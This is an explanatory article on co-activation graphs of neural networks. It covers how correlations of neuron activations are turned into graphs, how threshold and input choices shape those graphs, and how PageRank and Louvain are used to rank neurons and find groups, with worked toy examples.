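# Co-activation graphs of neural networks: ranking neurons with PageRank and finding groups with Louvain

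## What a co-activation graph is and what it is used for

In a co-activation graph of a trained neural network, each point is a neuron, and a line joins two neurons whose outputs rise and fall together over a set of inputs. Researchers build these graphs to find which neurons matter most to the network's results and which ones work as a group. They usually rank the neurons with PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages, and sort them into groups with the fast Louvain algorithm.

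### Neurons, activations and graphs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of small calculations, each carried out by a unit called a neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a factor set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces any negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen describe neurons as either activating and passing on an output, or lying dormant at 0 and so not affecting later calculations.

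Neurons sit in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, the last gives the answer, and everything in between is a hidden layer. In a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into fixed categories, the last layer has one neuron for each output class. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of 60,000 small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and a network trained on it ends in ten neurons, one for "dog", one for "ship" and so on. The network's answer is the class whose neuron has the highest activation. These last neurons are the only ones whose meaning people know in advance, which makes them useful landmarks on the map. (In image networks most of the hidden units are filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the picture. The literature on co-activation graphs counts each filter as one neuron.)

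Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers move together. Suppose someone runs a network on a thousand pictures and records two neurons' activations for each one. If both neurons are high on the same pictures and low on the same pictures, the correlation is close to 1. If one is high when the other is low, it is close to −1. If neither pattern holds, it is near 0.

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, and each edge can have a number called its weight. In a co-activation graph, the nodes are neurons, and the weight of an edge is the correlation between the activations of the two neurons it connects. Researchers usually drop edges whose correlation is below a set threshold. These edge weights are different from the network's own weights, which are parameters learned in training.

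### Correlation and wiring

A co-activation graph links neurons by the correlation between their activations. It ignores the network's own connections, which run forward from layer to layer and each have a direction and a strength. *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the graph as undirected, with edges possible between any two neurons at any depth. Two neurons in the same layer can therefore share a strong edge although no connection runs between them, and so can a filter near the input and the "ship" neuron in the output layer.

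A toy network with made-up numbers shows how far the two graphs can come apart. Neuron A sits in the first hidden layer. Neurons B and C sit in the second, and both take their input from A: B doubles it and C triples it. The second layer also holds two helper neurons, one of which outputs the amount by which A exceeds 2 and the other the amount by which A falls short of 2. Neuron D, in the third layer, adds the two helpers together, so that its activation is the distance of A from 2. Five inputs give these activations:

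| Input | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 2 |

B and C have a correlation of exactly 1, the strongest edge possible, because both depend on A. Neither influences the other, so forcing B to output 0 on every input does not change C's output.

A and D are the opposite case. Their correlation is exactly 0, so the graph has no edge between them. This is because correlation measures only a tendency to rise and fall together, and D falls and then rises as A increases. Yet A completely determines D, and if A is switched off so that it outputs 0, D stays at 2 for every input.

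In a simple feed-forward network, signals only travel forward, so any influence between two neurons in different layers must run from the earlier layer to the later one. A correlation alone does not establish that one neuron influences the other.

In the same toy network, the correlation between A and D is 1 on inputs 3, 4 and 5 but −1 on inputs 1, 2 and 3, even though the network is unchanged and D does the same job in both cases. A co-activation graph therefore describes a network together with a set of inputs, whereas the wiring stays fixed after training. This makes the method attractive for comparisons, because a researcher can build one graph from pictures of cats and another from pictures of dogs and look for differences. Those differences can be misleading, though, because two graphs can differ even when every neuron keeps its role.

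### The model from neuroscience

The idea of connecting nodes by the correlation of their activity comes from brain research. Horta (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks through Knowledge Extraction and Graph Analysis*, calls this model a functional graph. Its nodes are neurons or brain regions, and its edges are statistical correlations between their activity over time. The data can come from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. *Neuronal graphs* (2020) is a primer on graph theory for networks at the much finer scale of individual neurons. Researchers record these neurons by calcium imaging, which makes active cells light up under a microscope.

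Users of functional graphs mainly look for hubs and modules. A hub is a node with strong edges to many others. A module, or community, is a group of nodes joined more strongly to one another than expected by chance. A brain region whose activity tracks that of many other regions is a good candidate for a place where signals meet, and a set of regions whose activity rises and falls together throughout a scan is a good candidate for a system with a single function. Horta and colleagues were encouraged by this work, which they say had given insights into the architecture, development and evolution of brain networks.

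The analogy with functional brain graphs is imperfect in two ways. First, a functional brain graph is built from measurements taken over time, while a co-activation graph is usually built from separate inputs whose order doesn't matter. Second, nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a living human brain, so correlations of activity are often the best evidence available. In an artificial network, every connection and its strength are already known, so using correlations needs a different justification.

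Horta's answer is that functional graphs are useful where no explicit connections exist, or where the existing connections give only limited understanding, and that image networks are the second case. The connections produce the decisions, but a reader can learn very little about how from a list of their strengths. That is a fair reason to try another representation, but correlations in a co-activation graph still don't establish a mechanism, a weakness it shares with the functional brain graphs it is modeled on. Artificial networks are easier to experiment on, though. Anyone who has a copy of the network can switch off a neuron, run the same inputs again and compare the outputs, as in the toy example, and can repeat this for thousands of neurons. Researchers who scan human brains can rarely do anything similar.

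### How the method developed

*Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis* (Horta and Mileo, 2019), a workshop paper from Dublin City University, was the first on the method. Horta and Mileo built a graph of correlations between activations and tried it in two small experiments on image classification. They used the graph to find the neurons that matter most for predicting each class, and then to find groups of similar classes and see how the similarities affected the network. They also drew heatmaps of the parts of a picture that activate a given hidden neuron.

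In a 2021 paper, Horta and colleagues gave a fuller account of the method, formally defining it and comparing it with the alternatives of the time. Some of those alternatives extracted rules from a network, but they either treated it as a black box, which left the hidden layers unexplained, or worked only for certain kinds of layer. Others produced pictures of what a filter responds to, which a person then had to interpret one by one. A co-activation graph was meant to avoid both problems, because it covers every kind of layer and standard algorithms can search it automatically. The team built graphs for networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. The largest, for a network called MobileNetV2, had 4,012 nodes. They also ranked neurons by PageRank, which they presented as a new addition in this paper.

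In the same year, Daniyal Selani and Ilaria Tiddi, a co-author of the 2021 definition, extended the method from classifiers to autoencoders. Their paper is titled *Knowledge Extraction from Auto-Encoders on Anomaly Detection Tasks Using Co-activation Graphs*, according to *Three papers accepted in K-CAP 2021!* (KRR, 2021), a notice from Tiddi's research group. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, typically after compressing it in a narrow middle layer. If it is trained on ordinary data, it reproduces ordinary cases well and odd ones badly, so a large error is a sign of an anomaly. An autoencoder lacks the output neurons for classes such as "dog" or "ship" that make a classifier's graph easy to read, so any distinction between normal and anomalous cases has to come from the data or from the size of the error. The graph can still be built in the same way, because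 this requires only recorded activations. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2025) takes its formulas for edge weights and PageRank from Selani and Tiddi's paper.

Horta and Mileo connected the graph to outside sources of knowledge. They used these links to predict attributes of a new picture and to write a short explanation of why a network had mistaken one class for another. Horta's thesis also derives a taxonomy from the graph, a tree of classes and broader categories that one can compare with a tree made by people.

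Gross and Spieker extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to choose actions by trial and reward. In 2025, other researchers applied it to transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Horta had suggested this two years earlier.

### The hypothesis and the questions

All of this work depends on the key hypothesis of Horta and colleagues, that the knowledge in the co-activation graph reflects the knowledge the network acquired in training. The thesis divides this into two claims, that statistical dependencies between activations capture what a network knows, and that applying graph theory to those dependencies gives insight into how the network works. The first claim could be true and the second false, for example if a graph recorded every relevant dependency but PageRank still ranked the wrong neurons highest.

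A pattern in such a graph may also come from the inputs rather than from training. Pictures of shirts and pullovers look alike, so neurons that respond to sleeves would be active together on both, perhaps even in a network that had learned very little. To attribute a pattern to training, a researcher has to compare it with what appears in an untrained network, or in data scrambled to destroy the effect. Such a comparison case is called a null model.

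Researchers have used co-activation graphs to study three questions. One is which neurons matter. PageRank scores each node by the share of time a random walker spends there if it mostly follows edges, prefers heavier ones, and occasionally jumps to a random node. A neuron scores high when it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons. A high score does not establish that the neuron affects the network's output, but researchers can test this with ablation, which means switching off a neuron or a group of neurons and measuring how the output changes.

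The graph is also used to look for neurons that work together, by searching it for communities with the Louvain algorithm. Myllyaho and colleagues note from earlier research that specific groups of nodes tend to be responsible for specific outcomes after training, which gives some independent reason to expect such groups. But neurons that are active together don't necessarily work together. In the toy network, B and C would be in the same community even though neither affects the other.

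The remaining question is whether a network handles two classes, tasks or conditions with the same neurons in the same role, known as shared processing. It is the hardest of the three questions to answer from correlations. As early evidence, Horta and colleagues report that the classes with many shared neurons in the graph account for most of the network's errors. They suggest that retraining the shared neurons may help the network tell the classes apart. The finding is consistent with shared processing, but part of it would follow even without it. When a network confuses shirts with coats, its "shirt" and "coat" output neurons both tend to have high activations on the same pictures. Two output neurons that rise together will correlate with many of the same hidden neurons, whatever those hidden neurons contribute to either answer.

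## Building the graph from recorded activations

Horta and colleagues build a co-activation graph by running the trained network on a chosen set of inputs and recording one number per neuron for each input. They then correlate every pair of neurons and drop the weak edges. This method leaves several choices open, and some of them can change the graph a good deal.

### Recording one value per neuron

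For their digit and clothing networks, the team recorded activations on the test sets, which each contain 10,000 pictures that the networks did not see in training. This is a sensible default because a network can partly memorize its training pictures, so correlations on those pictures might not hold for new ones. The recording gives a table with a row for each picture and a column for each neuron, and every edge in the graph comes from this table. For 10,000 pictures and the 4,012 nodes of the MobileNetV2 graph, the table would have about 40 million entries.

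Filling in the table is easy for a fully connected layer because each neuron outputs a single number per picture. A convolutional filter outputs a grid of numbers called a feature map, with one number for each position it visits in the picture. Horta and colleagues reduce the grid to one number by taking its mean, which is called average pooling.

Taking the mean discards where the filter responded and whether it responded strongly in one place or weakly everywhere. For example, a filter with a 7 × 7 feature map might output 4.9 at one position and 0 at the other 48 on one picture, and 0.1 at all 49 positions on another. Both pictures get 0.1 in the table. Averaging can also make two filters look more alike than they are. If one filter responds only in the top left of a picture and another only in the bottom right, their means can still rise and fall together perfectly.

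Horta and colleagues acknowledge that pooling loses information. In his thesis, Horta defends it by arguing that feature maps tend to be sparse, with most positions at zero, and that one value per filter keeps the graph small. The argument from size is better, because sparsity doesn't help in the wheel example, where 48 of the 49 positions are zero and the mean still hides the difference.

The 2021 paper suggests giving each filter several nodes, one for each part of the picture it covers. With 49 nodes per filter, the number of pairs to correlate would grow about 2,400-fold. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022) avoid this by keeping one node per filter and comparing whole feature maps. They average each filter's map over the pictures of a class, subtract the average over all classes, and join the results for every class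 into one list per filter. Two filters have similar lists only if they respond in similar places to the same classes.

For some networks, researchers must also choose which activations to record. MobileNetV2 consists mostly of blocks that apply several convolutions in a row. Horta and colleagues recorded the output of each block's last convolution, because it is the block's final transformation.

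### Neurons that never fire

Some neurons output 0 on every input. Their correlation with other neurons is undefined, because a constant has no variation and the formula gives zero divided by zero. The person building the graph has to remove these neurons or keep them as nodes without edges. *Training Deep Spiking Auto-encoders without Bursting or Dying Neurons through Regularization* (2021), which studies networks whose neurons emit discrete pulses, excludes every neuron that emits no pulses in any example before correlating the rest. Anyone who does this should report how many neurons were removed, particularly when comparing graphs. A neuron can output 0 on every picture of a cat but be active on pictures of ships, so a graph built from cat pictures and one built from ship pictures can have different nodes.

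Neurons that are almost silent cause more trouble because the correlation calculation raises no error. If two neurons each fire on only one picture out of 1,000, and it is the same picture, their correlation is exactly 1, based on that single picture. A simple safeguard is to include a neuron only if it fires on some minimum number of inputs.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

The Pearson correlation of two neurons compares their deviations from their own averages. For activations x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

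r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where each sum runs over all inputs. The Spearman correlation is the same formula applied to ranks. The lowest activation of a neuron gets rank 1, the next lowest rank 2, and so on. Here are two neurons on five inputs:

| Input | E | F | Rank of E | Rank of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
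| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

The averages are 3 for E and 6 for F. The deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 for E, and −4, −5, −3, −2 and 14 for F. Multiplying them pairwise gives 8, 5, 0, −2 and 28, which add up to 39. The squared deviations add up to 10 for E and 250 for F, and the square root of 10 × 250 is 50. The Pearson correlation is therefore 39/50, or 0.78.

Each neuron's ranks average 3. The products of the two neurons' deviations from that average are 2, 2, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 9. The squared deviations add up to 10 for each neuron, so the Spearman correlation is 9/10, or 0.9.

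The two results differ because of F's large output on input 5. If that output were 200 instead of 20, the Pearson correlation would fall to 0.71 and the Spearman correlation would stay at 0.9. Horta and colleagues chose Spearman because they didn't expect activations to be linearly related. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives much the same reason for using it to draw what a neuron responds to: it picks up any steadily increasing relationship, straight or curved. It doesn't pick up a relationship that changes direction, so it is 0 for neurons A and D of the earlier toy network, as is the Pearson correlation.

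Tied activations each get the average of the ranks they occupy. This matters in networks that replace negative sums with zero. If a neuron outputs 0 on 900 of 1,000 inputs, all 900 zeros get rank 450.5. The Spearman correlation between two such neurons depends largely on whether they fire on the same inputs, and less on how strongly they fire.

With either formula, the edge weights in a graph constrain one another. If one neuron has correlations a and b with two others, those two must have a correlation of at least ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)). When a and b are both 0.9, this minimum is 0.62. Two neurons that closely follow a third therefore always have a strong edge between them, like B and C in the toy network.

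*Introduction to correlation networks*, a review by Masuda, Boyd and colleagues (2023), describes partial correlation as a natural remedy. It measures the correlation that remains between two nodes after subtracting whatever a linear formula can predict from all the other nodes. For a co-activation graph, the standard calculation requires at least as many inputs as neurons, and it breaks down when one neuron is an exact multiple of another, as C is of B. Partial correlations also vary more from sample to sample unless inputs far outnumber neurons.

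### How mixing classes creates an edge

The choice of inputs can produce a strong edge between neurons that have nothing to do with each other within any class. Take neurons J and K and eight pictures:

| Picture | Class | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | cat | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | cat | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | cat | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | ship | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | ship | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | ship | 7 | 5 |
| 8 | ship | 7 | 7 |

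The correlation between J's and K's activations is 0 among the cats and 0 among the ships. Over all eight pictures, however, both the Pearson and the Spearman correlation are 0.8, only because both neurons have higher activations on ships than on cats.

The correlation depends on how much of each neuron's variance comes from the difference between classes. J has a variance of 5 over the eight pictures. The gap between its cat average of 2 and its ship average of 6 contributes 4, and the spread within the classes contributes 1. K has the same split, so the correlation is 4/5. It also depends on the class proportions. If only one picture in ten were a ship, the Pearson correlation between J and K would be 0.59.

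The same effect occurs in graphs of genes that are active together. Masuda and colleagues give the example of two genes whose activity depends on temperature. If the individuals in the study come from places with different temperatures, the activity of the two genes will correlate, even if the genes are on different chromosomes.

Mixing classes can also hide an association. Suppose two neurons have activations of (5, 1) on one cat picture and (7, 3) on another, then (1, 5) and (3, 7) on two ship pictures. Their correlation is 1 within each class but −0.6 over all four pictures, so a graph that keeps only positive edges would leave them unconnected.

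A graph built over all inputs mostly shows which neurons respond to the same classes, while a graph built from one label shows which neurons vary together among pictures with that label. Horta and colleagues need a graph over all inputs because they want to connect hidden neurons to output classes. For example, the "ship" output neuron and a hidden filter that detects hulls are both high on ships and low on everything else. This contrast between classes makes the edge between them strong, and the edge might largely vanish if the graph were built from ships alone. Gross and Spieker build a separate graph for each label because they want to compare a network's behavior under different conditions.

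The edge between J and K in the mixed graph is weak evidence of shared processing, because it shows only that both neurons prefer ships, not that they work together when the network processes one. Building a separate graph for each label removes this problem, although a label may still cover a mixture of subjects. Pictures of ships include sailing boats and tankers, and two neurons that both prefer tankers will correlate within the class for the same reason that J and K correlate across classes.

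Separate graphs also need enough pictures for each label. When there are too few, one compromise is to subtract each neuron's class average from its activations and then correlate over all inputs together. This gives J and K a correlation of 0. Krug and colleagues instead use only the class averages and compare neurons by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. Subtracting the overall average of 4 gives both J and K the list (−2, 2), so their similarity is 1, whereas the earlier methods gave 0.8 and 0 from the same activations.

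Mostafa and Mondal (2021), in *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, weight edges by how often two neurons exceed their averages together, not by correlation. For each class, they select the 50 neurons in a layer with the highest average activation. Each pair of selected neurons gets a weight for that class, equal to the share of the class's pictures on which both neurons exceed their own averages for the class. The edge's weight is the sum of the pair's weights over all classes. J and K both exceed their averages on one cat in four and one ship in four, so if both were among the top 50 for each class, their edge would have a weight of 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5.

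Chance alone would produce that weight, because two unrelated neurons that each exceed their average half the time will both do so a quarter of the time. Measuring each neuron against its class average prevents the shift between cats and ships from inflating the weight, but it leaves the scale without a natural zero. A positive edge therefore does not by itself indicate an association.

### Dropping weak edges

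A graph of 4,012 neurons has 8,046,066 possible pairs, and nearly every pair has a nonzero correlation. Keeping an edge for each one would make the graph slow to analyze and too dense to read. Horta and colleagues therefore dropped all edges below a threshold of 0.3, which left the MobileNetV2 graph with 184,144 edges, about 2.3% of the possible pairs. The average neuron has about 92 edges.

Horta's thesis gives two reasons for the threshold value. First, Louvain and PageRank, like many graph methods, are not designed for negative weights, so only positive correlations could be kept. Second, a higher threshold would have left some output classes in disconnected parts of the graph.

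The need for positive weights would justify a threshold of 0, but not one of 0.3. What limits the threshold from above is the wish to keep the graph in one piece, and this depends on the most weakly attached classes. Masuda and colleagues describe a more formal version of the same idea, in which one takes the highest threshold that still connects all nodes, or 99% of them. It is a reasonable convention for getting a usable graph, but a correlation of 0.29 is not therefore meaningless or one of 0.31 important. Horta and colleagues concede that their threshold biases both the groups and the rankings, and that they have no systematic way of choosing it. (It affects modularity as well.)

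Alternatively, one can keep a fixed share of the pairs. Krug and colleagues keep the most similar 7.5% within a layer, a figure they also chose by trial. If the graph is still disconnected, they link each smaller piece to the largest one through the most similar pair of neurons between them. At 7.5%, the MobileNetV2 graph would have about 603,000 edges, more than three times its actual number.

The choice between a fixed threshold and a fixed share matters most when comparing two graphs. Suppose activations correlate more strongly on pictures of cats than on pictures of ships. With a threshold of 0.3, the cat graph will have more edges, and many graph measures change with the number of edges alone. Masuda and colleagues report this problem in brain imaging, where a difference in network structure between patients and healthy people can be a side effect of density. A fixed share gives both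 graphs the same density, but the ship graph then includes weaker pairs, which are more likely to be noise. The graphs also no longer show the difference in overall correlation, which may have been the most interesting finding.

Neither rule is right for every comparison, so the safest course is to try a range of values. A result from a co-activation graph that holds only at one value, such as 0.3, deserves little trust. Masuda and colleagues cite a study of children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder that built brain networks of 90 regions at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5 and looked for differences that held over a wide part of the range.

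*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a third kind of rule. For each unit, it keeps a fixed number of neighbors, the ones with the largest absolute correlations. Even units that correlate only weakly with all others therefore have neighbors.

Some researchers also discard the weights of the remaining edges. *Functional Network* (2022) builds a graph of hidden neurons from Pearson correlations and records each edge only as present or absent, so a correlation just above the threshold counts as much as one of 0.95. Masuda and colleagues advise against discarding the weights, and Horta and colleagues keep them.

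### What happens to negative correlations

A threshold of 0.3 removes the edge between two neurons whose correlation is −0.9, just as it does when the correlation is 0. Yet a correlation of −0.9 is as informative as one of 0.9, because either neuron's activation still predicts the other's well. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* describes such a pair as highly coherent and flips the sign of a neuron's picture where necessary so that negatively correlated neurons in a group do not cancel out.

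In a classifier, a graph with only positive edges leaves out evidence against a class. For example, a hidden neuron that responds to fur may have a strong negative correlation with the "ship" output neuron because the network uses fur to rule ships out. The graph can connect that neuron to "cat" and "dog", but it doesn't directly record its link to "ship".

Taking absolute values keeps the edge but loses its sign. The fur neuron would then be connected to "ship" as strongly as a hull detector is, and a search for communities might group all three. This is acceptable for finding neurons that carry related information, but misleading for finding neurons that are active together. The 2026 protocol keeps the distinction by labeling strongly negative pairs "antagonistic" and strongly positive ones "synergistic". Masuda and colleagues also describe community detection methods that use the sign,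 on the principle that positive edges belong inside communities and negative edges between them. One method computes modularity separately for the positive and negative edges, then combines the results.

Even these methods can miss neurons that exclude each other. Suppose two neurons output either 0 or 1, each fires on 10% of the inputs, and they never fire on the same input. Their correlation is only −0.11, because both are silent on 80% of the inputs, which counts as agreement. If they always fired together, the correlation would be 1. In a layer where most neurons are silent most of the time, strong negative correlations will be rare even if the neurons fire on entirely separate inputs.

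### How many inputs are enough

Two unrelated neurons rarely have a correlation of exactly 0 on a finite set of inputs. For n independent inputs, their Spearman correlation varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.23 for 20 inputs. A threshold of 0.3 is then only 1.3 standard deviations above 0, so under a normal curve roughly one unrelated pair in ten gets an edge by chance. The corresponding formula for Pearson correlations, which Masuda and colleagues give, leads to the same figure.

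The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of inputs. The last column shows how many edges a graph of 4,012 neurons would have if all its neurons were unrelated.

| Independent inputs | Standard deviation | Unrelated pairs above 0.3 | Edges by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | about 10% | about 800,000 |
| 50 | 0.14 | about 1.8% | about 140,000 |
| 100 | 0.10 | about 0.14% | about 11,000 |
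| 10,000 | 0.01 | practically none | practically none |

With 20 inputs, chance alone would produce more than four times as many edges as the real MobileNetV2 graph has. With the 10,000 pictures of a full test set, chance is very unlikely to produce a correlation above the 0.3 threshold. Even a correlation of 0.05 would be five standard deviations from 0, so the threshold removes many weak associations that are probably real.

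The normal curve is unreliable for neurons that rarely fire. With 20 inputs, two unrelated neurons that each fire only once have a 1 in 20 chance of firing on the same input. If they do, their correlation is exactly 1, so no threshold can remove the edge between them.

Chance edges also tend to form clusters. If a neuron happens to correlate strongly with two others, those two are likely to correlate with each other, for the reason given above. Masuda and colleagues note that thresholded graphs of random, independent data contain many triangles. Researchers can therefore find apparent groups in a graph of pure noise, so they need a null model to estimate how strong such groups would be.

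All these figures assume independent inputs, but each state on a robot's journey closely resembles the one before. If the correlation between successive activations is p for one neuron and q for the other, a standard approximation for a steady series puts the effective number of inputs at n(1 − pq)/(1 + pq). When p and q are both 0.9, 200 successive states are equivalent to about 21 independent ones. The false edge rate is then back to roughly one in ten pairs, even though the dataset contains about ten times as many states.

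The same caution applies to frames from one video, words from one text, and the sets of 12 and 206 states that Gross and Spieker collected from one trained policy. Taking inputs from many separate journeys, videos or texts reduces the error more than taking more inputs from the same one.

### A six-neuron example

The calculations that follow use a graph small enough to check by hand. It has six neurons in two groups of three. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 have correlations of 0.6 with one another, and so do neurons 4, 5 and 6. Neurons 3 and 4, which are in different groups, also have a correlation of 0.6. The other eight pairs each have a correlation of 0.2.

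| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **2** | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **3** | 0.6 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **4** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **5** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |
| **6** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

A threshold of 0.3 removes the eight weak pairs and leaves 7 of the 15 possible edges: three inside each group and the one between neurons 3 and 4. Any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.6 gives the same graph. A threshold of 0.2 or lower keeps all 15 edges, and one above 0.6 removes them all.

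The table gives the true correlations, but correlations measured on a small sample could produce a different graph. With 20 independent inputs, a pair whose true correlation is 0.2 has about a one in three chance of a measured correlation above 0.3. Two or three of the eight weak edges would typically remain in the graph, and the groups would look less separate than they are.

Dropping the weak edges also changes how much the neurons differ in weighted degree, which is the sum of a neuron's edge weights. With all 15 edges, neurons 3 and 4 have a weighted degree of 2.2 and the other four have 1.8. After the cut, neurons 3 and 4 have 1.8 and the others have 1.2. The difference grows from 22% to 50%, although no correlation has changed.

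## Ranking neurons with PageRank

Weighted degree already ranks the neurons. In the six-neuron example, it puts neurons 3 and 4, which connect the two groups, ahead of the other four. PageRank also accounts for how well connected a neuron's neighbors are. Horta and colleagues computed both scores for their networks. On a co-activation graph, the two rankings are usually close because a walker can cross every edge in both directions.

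### The random walker

Gleich (2014), in *PageRank beyond the Web*, explains PageRank with an imaginary web surfer who tosses a coin on every page, then either clicks a random link or moves to a page unrelated to the current one. In a co-activation graph, the surfer becomes a walker who moves from neuron to neuron. With probability d, the damping factor, the walker follows an edge, and an edge with twice the weight is twice as likely to be the one. Otherwise the walker jumps to a neuron drawn at random from the whole graph. A neuron's PageRank is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run:

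PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ A(ij) × PR(j) / D(j)

Here PR(i) is the score of neuron i, N is the number of neurons in the graph, and the sum runs over all neighbors j of i. A(ij) is the weight of the edge between i and j, and D(j) is the weighted degree of j. The first term comes from the jumps. In the second term, A(ij)/D(j) is the probability that a walker that leaves j along an edge arrives at i. With d at 0.85, the walker jumps about once every seven steps.

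Probabilities can't be negative, so the formula needs positive edge weights. Suppose a neuron has edges of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.9. Its weighted degree is 0.2, and the three "probabilities" are 3, 2.5 and −4.5. A computer will still produce scores from these numbers, but the scores no longer describe a random walk. Gross and Spieker use the correlations themselves as weights and don't mention a threshold or any other treatment of negative values, so the meaning of their scores is uncertain.

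Neurons without edges cause a smaller problem. The walker can reach them by jumping but has no edge to leave by, so the printed formula loses part of the total score at every step. Gleich shows that dividing all the scores by their sum fixes this, and the result is the same as if the walker always jumped after reaching such a neuron. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but scores from two graphs are comparable only after it is made.

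### The calculation

Each score depends on the neighbors' scores, so the usual method is to guess all of them and apply the formula repeatedly. In the six-neuron graph, each neuron starts at 1/6, or 0.1667. Neurons 1 and 2 have two equal edges each and pass half their score to neuron 3. Neuron 4 has three equal edges and passes on a third. After one update, the score of neuron 3 is

0.15/6 + 0.85 × (0.0833 + 0.0833 + 0.0556) = 0.2139

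Updating all six neurons four times gives:

| Updates | Neurons 3 and 4 | Neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1667 | 0.1667 |
| 1 | 0.2139 | 0.1431 |
| 2 | 0.2072 | 0.1464 |
| 3 | 0.2081 | 0.1459 |
| 4 | 0.2080 | 0.1460 |

The scores settle at about 0.208 and 0.146. Gleich proves that there is only one solution and that the calculation reaches it from any starting point. If the starting values add up to 1, the total error after k updates is at most 2 × 0.85^k. Larger graphs can need many more updates. For 4,012 neurons, the total error is guaranteed to be below 1% of the mean score after 84 updates, which a laptop can do in moments.

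A person running the calculation doesn't know the error, only how much each score changed in the last update. Gleich also gives an upper bound on the remaining total error, which is the sum of these changes over all neurons divided by 1 − d. With d = 0.85, the bound is 6.7 times the sum. A sound stopping rule therefore multiplies the sum by 6.7 and compares the result with a typical score.

### Why the scores stay close to weighted degree

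Without jumps, the walker in the six-neuron graph would spend time at each neuron in proportion to its weighted degree. The degrees add up to 8.4, so the shares are 1.8/8.4, or 0.214, for neurons 3 and 4 and 1.2/8.4, or 0.143, for the others. These shares stay constant because the walker crosses each edge equally often in both directions. For example, it is at neuron 3 for 0.214 of the time and moves from there to neuron 1 with probability 1/3, so 0.071 of its steps go from neuron 3 to neuron 1. It is at neuron 1 for 0.143 of the time and moves from there to neuron 3 with probability 1/2, so 0.071 of its steps also go from neuron 1 to neuron 3.

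This holds for any connected undirected graph, apart from the special case in which the nodes fall into two sets and all edges run between the sets. (A single triangle rules that out, and co-activation graphs are full of triangles.) Only the jumps pull PageRank away from the degree shares:

| Damping factor | Neurons 3 and 4 | Neurons 1, 2, 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only jumps) | 0.167 | 0.167 |
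| 0.5 | 0.192 | 0.154 |
| 0.85 | 0.208 | 0.146 |
| 1 (no jumps) | 0.214 | 0.143 |

Grolmusz (2012), in *A Note on the PageRank of Undirected Graphs*, shows that with uniform jumps, PageRank scores equal degree shares only if all nodes have the same degree. This corrects the common claim that the two are proportional. He also shows that the total gap between the scores and the degree shares is at most the total gap between the degree shares and a uniform distribution, and at least (1 − d)/(1 + d) times that gap. For the six neurons, these limits are 0.190 and 0.015, and the actual gap is 0.025.

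Larger graphs behave similarly. Avrachenkov, Kadavankandy and colleagues prove in *PageRank in Undirected Random Graphs* (2017) that in big random graphs without communities or extreme differences in degree, PageRank approaches d times the degree share plus (1 − d)/N. This expression ranks nodes by degree. Even for six neurons, it gives 0.207 and 0.146. Perra and Fortunato argue in *Spectral centrality measures in complex networks* (2008) that for nodes with many neighbors, the part of PageRank that comes from the walk is roughly proportional to degree at any damping factor, because differences among the neighbors average out. They found the same pattern in a graph of 794,184 web pages after discarding the direction of the links. The average neuron in the MobileNetV2 graph has about 92 neighbors, so their differences should average out too, unless the neighbors all come from one unusual part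 of the graph.

### What PageRank can add

In an undirected graph, a neighbor with a high degree divides its PageRank score among many edges, so the usual description of PageRank, that a node gains importance from important neighbors, is misleading. *Power-law hypothesis for PageRank on undirected graphs* (Henning, van der Hofstad and Litvak, 2024) rearranges the formula to give a node's PageRank divided by its degree. This ratio is the damping factor d times the average of the neighbors' ratios, plus a term that is larger for nodes with a lower degree. Nodes that rank higher by PageRank than by degree are therefore often neighbors of low-degree nodes.

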